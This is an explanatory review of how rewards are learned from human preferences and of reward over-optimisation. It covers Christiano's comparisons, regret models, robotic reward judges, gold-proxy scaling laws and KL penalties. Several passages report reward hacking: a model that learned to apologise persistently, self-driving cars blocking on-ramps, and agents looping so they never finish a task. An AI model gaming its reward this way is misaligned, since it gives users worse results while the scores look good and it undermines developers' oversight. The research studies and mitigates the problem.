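To find out what the trained model responded to, two people read 50 texts from each task whose ratings from the model were much higher than their ratings under the criteria, and compared them with texts where the two ratings agreed. They often noticed clear writing or a twist and, in fewer texts, novelty. These qualities are easy to name, but to apply the criterion "novel", a judge also has to know what other people have already written. The trained model had an advantage there because it was trained on thousands of other texts from the same field.

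The gap affects which text a predictor would select. In some tasks, people had chosen between several texts in a group, such as the answers to one question, so the researchers could check how often each predictor's favourite was one that people had chosen. The trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Here are five of them:

| What people favoured | Trained model's lead, in percentage points | Odds in its favour when the favourites differed |
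|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Accepted papers | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers in mathematics | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers picked for a conference spotlight | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Popular stories | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

When the criteria and the trained model disagreed about which story readers liked best, and one of them was right, it was the criteria two times out of five. The criteria are a worse guide than the trained model, but still useful.

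The researchers also tested the two predictors on machine-written texts. They had three language models produce 18 responses to each prompt, with instructions that ranged from casual to literary, added responses by people, and compared how the two predictors ranked the full set. On average, the trained model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. A random pick would average around the 50th.

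Over 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to give higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the trained model for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the trained model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

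Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting texts by written criteria loses some of people's unstated preferences. That may well be true, but no human readers judged the generated texts, so the test can't show which selection method picked better ones. The test also involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers only picked the highest-scoring text from a small set, which optimises the score much less strongly than training a model to maximise it, as developers do when they train on rubrics.

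### Is the gap really tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as whatever the trained model learned that the criteria don't reproduce. They acknowledge that ruling out other explanations doesn't prove that this remainder is tacit knowledge. They also trained the full model only once per task. For nearly all the tasks, they lack records of individual judges, so they can't separate unstated standards that people share from differences in personal taste.

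The size of the gap also depends on who applies the criteria. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions and found that language models and people can weigh the same features quite differently. A typical increase in the variety of sources an answer cited raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human judges, but by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four language models. Two of the models also strongly preferred longer answers, but the people did not. The judges in this study gave overall verdicts, whereas Spangher and colleagues set the weight of each criterion by how well it predicted human choices, so their judge mainly had to apply the criteria accurately.

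People also find written criteria hard to apply consistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who used the same written code under identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

No expert wrote a rubric for the study. A good editor might think of criteria that the search methods missed, though a program that compares thousands of successful and unsuccessful stories might find criteria that no editor would mention. So a share of 57% or 72% is an estimate of how much a particular language model can recover from the best of the written criteria that the searches found, not of how much of their taste readers could explain if asked. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* had a different problem, because they named a cause clearly but it was the wrong one.

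The records of success are imperfect too. Citations measure attention as well as merit, and whether a project accepts a piece of code depends partly on its maintainers' priorities. The features that predicted citations for academic papers agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes, so either at least one of these is a poor measure of quality or they measure different kinds of quality. A model trained on these records learns people's taste along with the effects of timing and attention, and its score doesn't show how much came from each. Even a perfect record of people's choices wouldn't settle how much weight their unstated preferences should get.

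## Can the judgement be learned from comparisons?

Spangher and colleagues trained their predictors on votes, prizes and other existing records. No such records exist for how a robot moves, so engineers who want to learn a reward for its movements have to collect the judgements themselves. The usual method goes back to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips of it moving.

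### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds, and a person can't demonstrate one with a one-legged robot's body. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks together. One controls the robot, and the other is a reward model that gives a number to each step. The method has five parts:

1. The robot moves around, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
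2. The software picks two segments of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person as video clips.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared. The software discards answers of the last kind.
4. The software adjusts the reward model so that the clips people prefer tend to have higher totals. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total as its score.
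5. The robot trains on the updated rewards and produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The backflip took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 comparisons, they taught another robot to move forward on one leg. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on about 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' own reward functions. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent still failed to complete the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

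Repeating the comparisons throughout training matters. In one test, simulated raters made all their comparisons at the start, when the agent had barely learned anything. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on forever.

Other researchers later applied this approach to text, as in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems whose developers used it.

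### Judging what happened or how well it was done

The fourth part of the method assumes that people choose by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a clip:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t} r_t$$

Some of the 2017 results suggest that people pay attention to more than this. In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by passing other cars. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even before the player had passed one. This helped the agent trained on their comparisons do better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

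*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret instead. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big]$$

where V* is the highest total reward an agent could still collect from a given state. Regret is what was available at the start, minus what the agent collected and what it can still collect afterwards. It is zero if every decision was as good as possible and positive otherwise. The regret model uses the same logistic curve as before, but predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip with lower regret.

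The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a serious crash. In the other, a crash looks likely, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash scores -100 points and a scrape scores -5 (these numbers are invented).

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total at the start | 0 | −5 |
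| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that more than 99% of people will prefer the car heading for the wall, since nothing bad has happened to it yet. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the escape, as the researchers suspect most readers would.

When outcomes depend on chance, the paper measures the regret of each step as V* minus the expected total from taking the chosen action and then acting as well as possible. This removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

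Regret has its own demanding assumptions. Raters have to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a field they don't know well, and care more about the decision than the outcome. The researchers think people can judge by either one, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### Rewards that people's answers can't tell apart

The two models also differ in what an engineer could learn from unlimited data. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited answers to every possible comparison, given according to that model, would always be enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The researchers proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model often isn't.

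One problem appears when an engineer adds a constant c to the reward for every step. If two clips, A and B, both have k steps, the difference between their totals stays the same:

$$\Big(\sum_{A} r_t + kc\Big) - \Big(\sum_{B} r_t + kc\Big) = \sum_{A} r_t - \sum_{B} r_t$$

The partial return model therefore predicts the same choices before and after the change, but the best policy can change completely. Suppose a robot stands three steps from a door, loses 1 point per step, and stops when it goes through. Walking straight there earns −3 points, while taking ten steps earns −10. If every step's reward rises by 2, the direct route earns 3 points and the ten-step route earns 10. The robot can then earn unlimited points by never going through the door.

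If every run has the same length, the constant does no harm, because all runs gain equally from it. Christiano and colleagues did remove runs of varying length, though their reason was that the moment a run ends can reveal information about the task. In the later researchers' experiments with tasks that could end early, the partial return model did extremely badly unless they corrected for the problem.

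Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a bet with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. People compare one-step clips of the three possible results in pairs and always choose the one with the higher reward.

| Prize | Average value of the bet | Best action | How people rank the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.5 | Bet | Win, safe, loss |
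| 9 | −0.5 | Play safe | Win, safe, loss |

The ranking is the same in both rows, so no number of answers could show whether the agent should bet. If people judged by regret instead, they would prefer both clips of the bet, including the losing one, to playing safe when the prize is 11, and they would prefer playing safe to both clips when it is 9.

This proof assumes that people never make mistakes. If their choices follow the logistic curve instead, their mistakes carry information, because people confuse options more often when the options are close in value. But at the scale used here, raters would choose the safe clip over the win about 2 times in 100,000 with a prize of 11 and about 12 times in 100,000 with a prize of 9, so an engineer would need an enormous number of comparisons to see the difference.

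### The delivery study

To find out how people choose, the researchers built a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Either event ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, taught them these values as amounts of money, and let them practise. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

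They scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to people's actual answers. The last column converts the loss into a rough figure for the probability the model typically gave those answers.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

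Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A second analysis supports the idea behind regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial return model. Without those clips, that model produced driving worse than random moves.

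The main obstacle to using regret is the computation it requires. Each time the candidate reward changes, the software has to estimate the best possible behaviour under the new reward before it can calculate any regret. The researchers found an efficient approximation for their game, whose reward depends on only six features. The calculation is much harder for a chatbot or a robot with cameras.

### Why the wrong assumption often works

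Knox and colleagues explain how systems trained under the partial return assumption could have succeeded even if people judge by regret. The partial return and regret models both add up a number for each step and put the difference between two clips into the same logistic curve. They differ only in what the number means. If people judge by regret, software that tries to learn rewards from their comparisons will instead learn each action's advantage, which is the step's regret with the sign reversed.

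The robot three steps from the door shows how the two differ:

| Action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the door | −1 | 0 |
| Stand still | −1 | −1 |
| Step away from the door | −1 | −2 |

The reward is the same for all three actions, so the robot has to explore to learn which one is best. With the advantage, it can tell immediately. Stepping away has an advantage of −2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

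Knox and colleagues proved that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. These advantages work as a very helpful kind of reward shaping. In simulations, agents learned faster from them than from the true reward, even when the advantages came from preference data and contained errors.

The errors can still cause bad behaviour when a task can end early. Suppose the software overestimates every advantage in the table by 1.5. Standing still then earns 0.5 points per step, and the robot never goes through the door. More generally, if an agent can earn a positive total by going in a loop, it has no reason to finish. If every loop loses points, it will try to finish even when the task is to keep going. The researchers trained agents 1,080 times in small grid worlds and compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with choosing the action that had the highest number.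 The results differed in 75 cases, and whether loops gained or lost points correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them.

A partial remedy is to extend the clips past the end of a run with extra steps that have zero reward. This gives the software a fixed point for comparison and pulls the best action's number in each state closer to zero, where it should be. Choosing the action with the highest number avoids the problem altogether, since adding the same constant to every action's number doesn't change which is highest.

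The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, without considering the rest of the conversation. If the score is an ordinary reward, this leaves out later benefits. For example, a ferry chatbot may do best to ask which day a passenger is travelling, although the question only helps in the next message. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later messages, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct, even though the training code is the same.

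This interpretation gives a better justification for what developers already do, but it depends on raters giving credit for benefits they haven't seen yet. The paper doesn't test whether they do, because all its experiments used simulated preferences that followed the regret model exactly. The paper also warns against relying on the partial return assumption just because it often works, since it can still make agents seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

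### Learning which moments count

Another approach is to let a network work out from the data how people combine the steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped two parts of the standard assumption: that rewards are Markov, and that all steps count equally. They score a clip as

$$\sum_{t} w_t\, r_t$$

where the reward r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t can depend on the whole clip. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. One part reads the clip in order and produces the rewards. Another compares all the steps with one another and produces the weights, which add up to 1. The researchers justify the weights by citing Kahneman's work on remarkable moments.

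Suppose one clip shows a robot that carries a cup well for two steps and then drops it, with rewards of 1, 1 and −4. A second clip shows a robot that is clumsy throughout and gets −1 at every step. With equal weights, the first clip scores −0.67 and the second −1, so the clip with the dropped cup ranks higher. If the network has learned to give the drop a weight of 0.8 and the other two steps 0.1 each, the first clip scores −3 and ranks below the second.

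Kim and colleagues trained several reward models on the same human preferences, then trained agents on the rewards. The agents learned from recorded behaviour in three groups of tasks: guiding a four-legged robot through mazes, making simulated robots hop or walk, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Reward | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
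|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Older network with memory | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The Preference Transformer did nearly as well as the task's own reward in hopping and walking. It more than doubled the standard model's score in the mazes, but its lead with the robot arm was small. The older network could also use history, but it gained little in the mazes and did worse than the standard model with the arm, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. The weights may be responsible, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

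After training, Kim and colleagues keep the rewards and discard the weights, so the agent maximises an ordinary sum of the rewards. The weights help the network learn which steps deserve a high or low reward, but discarding them loses part of what it learned about how people judge a whole clip. In the example with the cup, the agent would be trained on 1, 1 and −4, with no extra weight on the drop.

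### Changing the raters instead of the model

All of these researchers tried to make the model fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead used the delivery game again to compare three ways of influencing people to choose as the model predicts.

In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it, but weren't told to use the number. Calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so the experiment was a test of whether people could be influenced at all. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. In the last, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which corresponds to partial return, or "Which path reflects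 better decision-making?", which corresponds to regret.

The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
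| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group also followed regret fairly closely without help, which left less room for improvement. The control group in the new game fitted the regret model better than the people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

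The wording of a question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, because they wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

Most of the interventions also led to better reward functions. But when people learned to calculate partial return and then applied it in the same game, their answers fitted the partial return model better and produced worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problem. The software can learn less from raters who follow a flawed model faithfully than from raters who ignore it.

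These interventions may change the judgement that the engineers want to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is reasonable for the delivery game, where the researchers told everyone what coins and sheep were worth. It is much less clear for a poem or a piece of advice, where nobody gives the rater a list of values. A rater who learns to add up the merits of each line may come to care less about how the poem works as a whole. The students who wrote down their reasons for liking a jam seem to have changed their ratings in a similar way.

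Still, simply asking "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either. It is also a choice of wording, and raters have to decide for themselves what it means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard such judgements as survey answers, which depend partly on the survey. They suggest deliberately collecting several sets of answers, each to a different question. One set might show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a bad idea. An engineer who knows which question people answered in each set can use both.

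### How well do learned judges of robots work now?

Christiano and colleagues trained a new reward model for each task. Many recent reward models are general judges that score a robot's progress on whatever task the user describes. They are built on large models that can interpret images and text. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some, including Robometer, had learned partly from comparisons between runs. Others had learned from progress labels or were general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

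Annotators went through the videos frame by frame and marked when the robot completed part of its task and when it undid some of its progress, for example by knocking over something it had already put in place. The researchers could then compare each judge's score with the actual state of the task.

The best judges ranked finished runs well. When several runs of the same task ended at different levels of completion, the top three judges picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. A random choice would have been right less than half the time. The tenth of runs that Robometer rated highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

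Judging progress during a run was much harder. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images from a video, it recognised 92% of the moments when the robot made progress but only 36% of the robot's setbacks. Two thirds of the setbacks the model reported weren't real. When it saw the whole video in order, 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it caught only 24% of all the real ones. So changing the question affects AI judges as well as human ones.

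Many judges seem to have learned to give later moments higher scores. Liang and colleagues looked at runs in which the robot lost ground or never finished, because elapsed time and real progress differ there. For nearly two thirds of the judges, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these runs. In one video, a robot that was supposed to put books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after about 20 seconds. Five of the nine judges whose scores the researchers plotted lowered their scores, but two ended with a higher score than before the accident.

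The likely explanation is that the training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the robot gets closer to its goal as time passes, so a judge that tracks time fits them about as well as one that tracks progress. A common test also fails to distinguish the two, because it checks whether scores rise over the course of successful runs, and a score based only on elapsed time would pass perfectly.

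General-purpose models noticed drops fairly often, but they were barely better than chance at noticing when a robot had carefully put an object in the wrong place. Such a placement looks like success to anyone who hasn't checked the instructions. The judges also had no way to report that the camera wasn't showing what they needed to see. When the view showed nothing relevant, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

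How much these errors matter depends on how engineers use the scores. The strongest judges can usually rank several finished runs correctly, which is all engineers need to choose the best one. But to train a robot with a reward at every step, engineers need scores that fall when the robot undoes its work or follows the wrong instruction, and none of the 27 judges reliably produced such scores.

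## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard?

When a reward is used only to pick the best of several finished robot runs, its errors matter little, because it only has to score a few ordinary candidates correctly. Errors matter much more in training, which makes high-scoring outputs more common, including some that were very rare in the data used to build the reward. The reward's scores are least reliable for those rare outputs.

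Lambert writes in his course slides that over-optimisation, in which quality falls while the reward keeps rising, tends to produce wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

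### Recent measurements

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so researchers usually replace the people with a large reward model, called the gold reward. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold reward's outputs, then optimise the proxy and score the results with the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Then they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and applied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

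This peak rose very slowly as the number of comparisons grew. Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that model is than the original to write each one.

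The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If pM rises from 50 to 5,000, the limit set by the data rises only from 3.0σ to 4.3σ. Moving the model further than the data supports does not improve it further and risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM).

The square root of the logarithm fitted the results well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiments are better evidence of slow growth than of this exact formula. They also used no human raters and did not train a language model on the proxy.

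*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did train a policy, although it had only 410 million parameters. Its gold score collapsed and became negative once its KL divergence passed about 200. Over-optimisation still appears in recent experiments, but these two don't show how severe it is in the largest chatbots.

### The original curves

The gold-reward design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

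$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The α term represents the improvement from optimisation, and β determines how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. The score falls back to zero when d reaches 5.

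Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, halving β would double the peak. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so larger proxies helped mainly by delaying and reducing the decline. The size of the language model mattered less. The larger of the two models tested gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

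Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation in these methods, so a bias towards long answers doesn't fully explain it.

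All of these experiments measure a gap between two models and leave out any gap between the larger model and people. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that their language model could exploit even the gold reward if they optimised the model hard enough.

### Lucky errors

Part of the problem is that some responses score well by luck. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a very high score probably has both good quality and a lucky error. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises, on average, by only half as much as the score, so a response that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points better.

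The response is still better than average, and choosing a higher score still improves quality, so this kind of luck can't explain why quality falls.

It can if bad responses have larger errors than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If μ is the average score and σ the spread, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

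$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer outscores a wrong one about 80% of the time. The paper's approximation gives these top scores:

| Answers to choose from | Best correct answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
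| 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

With more than about 90 answers to choose from, a wrong one tends to get the highest reward. This figure is rough, partly because the approximation ignores how many answers of each kind there are. But it shows why a reward that ranks most pairs correctly can be a bad way to pick one answer from thousands.

### What the reward leaves out

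Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to the proxy failing on unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep doing so far beyond the point where length helps. The researchers compare this to a reward that omits something people care about, which is a systematic error rather than a chance one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the harm that can result when a reward omits something people value. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A robot receives a proxy reward that includes only some of these attributes and increases that reward as far as the resources allow.

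Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Here is a possible course of optimisation, with invented starting values:

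| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the proxy and the total value rise together. After the balanced stage, further increases in the proxy reduce the total. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 points and the total loses 1.86. As long as the omitted attributes use any resources, the system can raise its proxy by taking those resources away.

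The damage in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. The theorem shows that it can be unlimited. Whatever level of value people name, optimising a fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually take them below it, under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, so that a huge amount of one attribute can't make up for a severe lack of another.
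- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, when each attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as there is more of it. If this condition fails, the loss is not guaranteed.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot optimises, but it assumes that the attributes compete for resources and that optimisation continues without limit. In practice, engineers can stop training early, and some qualities barely compete. For example, a chatbot doesn't have to be ruder to be more accurate. But brevity and completeness do compete, so optimising a reward for only one of them will tend to reduce the other.

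### The KL penalty

The usual protection is the KL penalty, which Jaques and colleagues used to keep their melodies close to real songs. Their training objective is

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}[q \,\|\, p]$$

where τ is a sequence, r(τ) is its reward, p is the probability distribution of the pretrained network and q is that of the new one. The constant c sets the balance, and a larger c gives the reward less influence. The distribution that maximises this objective is

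$$q(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/c}$$

so the new network starts from the old probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that depends on the reward.

Suppose a pretrained chatbot's ordinary answers all have a reward of 0, but one in a million of its answers is nonsense that a faulty reward model scores at 5. If the penalty for departing from the pretrained model has a weight c of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of nonsense by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and nonsense makes up about 2% of the new chatbot's answers. If c is 0.25, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and nearly every answer is nonsense. A strong enough penalty limits the damage because the pretrained model rarely produces nonsense.

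The same example shows why a small average error is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. The reward model's average error over the pretrained chatbot's answers is 5 in a million, which almost any test would miss. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, cites a result by Fluri and colleagues that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to a policy that falls far short of the best one. This can happen because an error test weights outputs by how common they are before training, and training changes those frequencies.

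Because the factor grows exponentially with the reward, errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a policy could do nearly as well with a reward that ranks only about the top 40% of responses correctly as with one that ranks them all correctly. The paper later applies this idea to rubrics.

The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can't supply what the reward lacks, because the only information it adds comes from that model. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If a chatbot's answers often lacked a quality that the reward omits, they will still often lack it after training.

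The penalty can preserve the original network's faults. One of the three melody networks kept repeating notes, probably because its method directly mixed in the original network's probabilities, which strongly favoured repetition.

It also gives little protection against a shortcut that is already likely under the pretrained model. When Jaques and colleagues used their method on drug-like molecules, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and ease of synthesis improved. But an overall score for resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The new model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which scored well on the other measures. Since carbon was already very likely under the pretrained model, choosing more of it drew little penalty. The reward included the drug score but gave it too little weight.

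### When is a penalty enough?

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They call this behaviour the base policy and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions it visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

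One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time. But the cars trained on this proxy blocked the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

They prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If G is the gain in the proxy, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

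$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the formula gives −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

This suggests two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more. If an action becomes 1,000 times more likely, its contribution to KL depends on the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while its contribution to χ² depends on 1,000 itself.

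The other change is to compare a policy with the base policy on the situations it reaches as well as the choices it makes in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. This change makes no difference for a chatbot that writes a single response.

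The table shows the true reward in four tasks, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | Revised penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

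Each penalty avoided the worst results. The revised penalty clearly helped with glucose, but its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best strength for each penalty, and these results are for those strengths. In practice, engineers use a proxy because they don't know the true reward, so they would have to choose the strength with less information.

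### Asking several reward models

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and tried three ways of combining their scores. In an invented example, the five models give a padded answer 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and all give a crisp answer 5.

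| Combined score | Padded | Crisp |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.2 | 5 |
| Lowest | 4 | 5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.3 | 5 |

The average still favours the padded answer because of one model's mistake. The other two methods don't.

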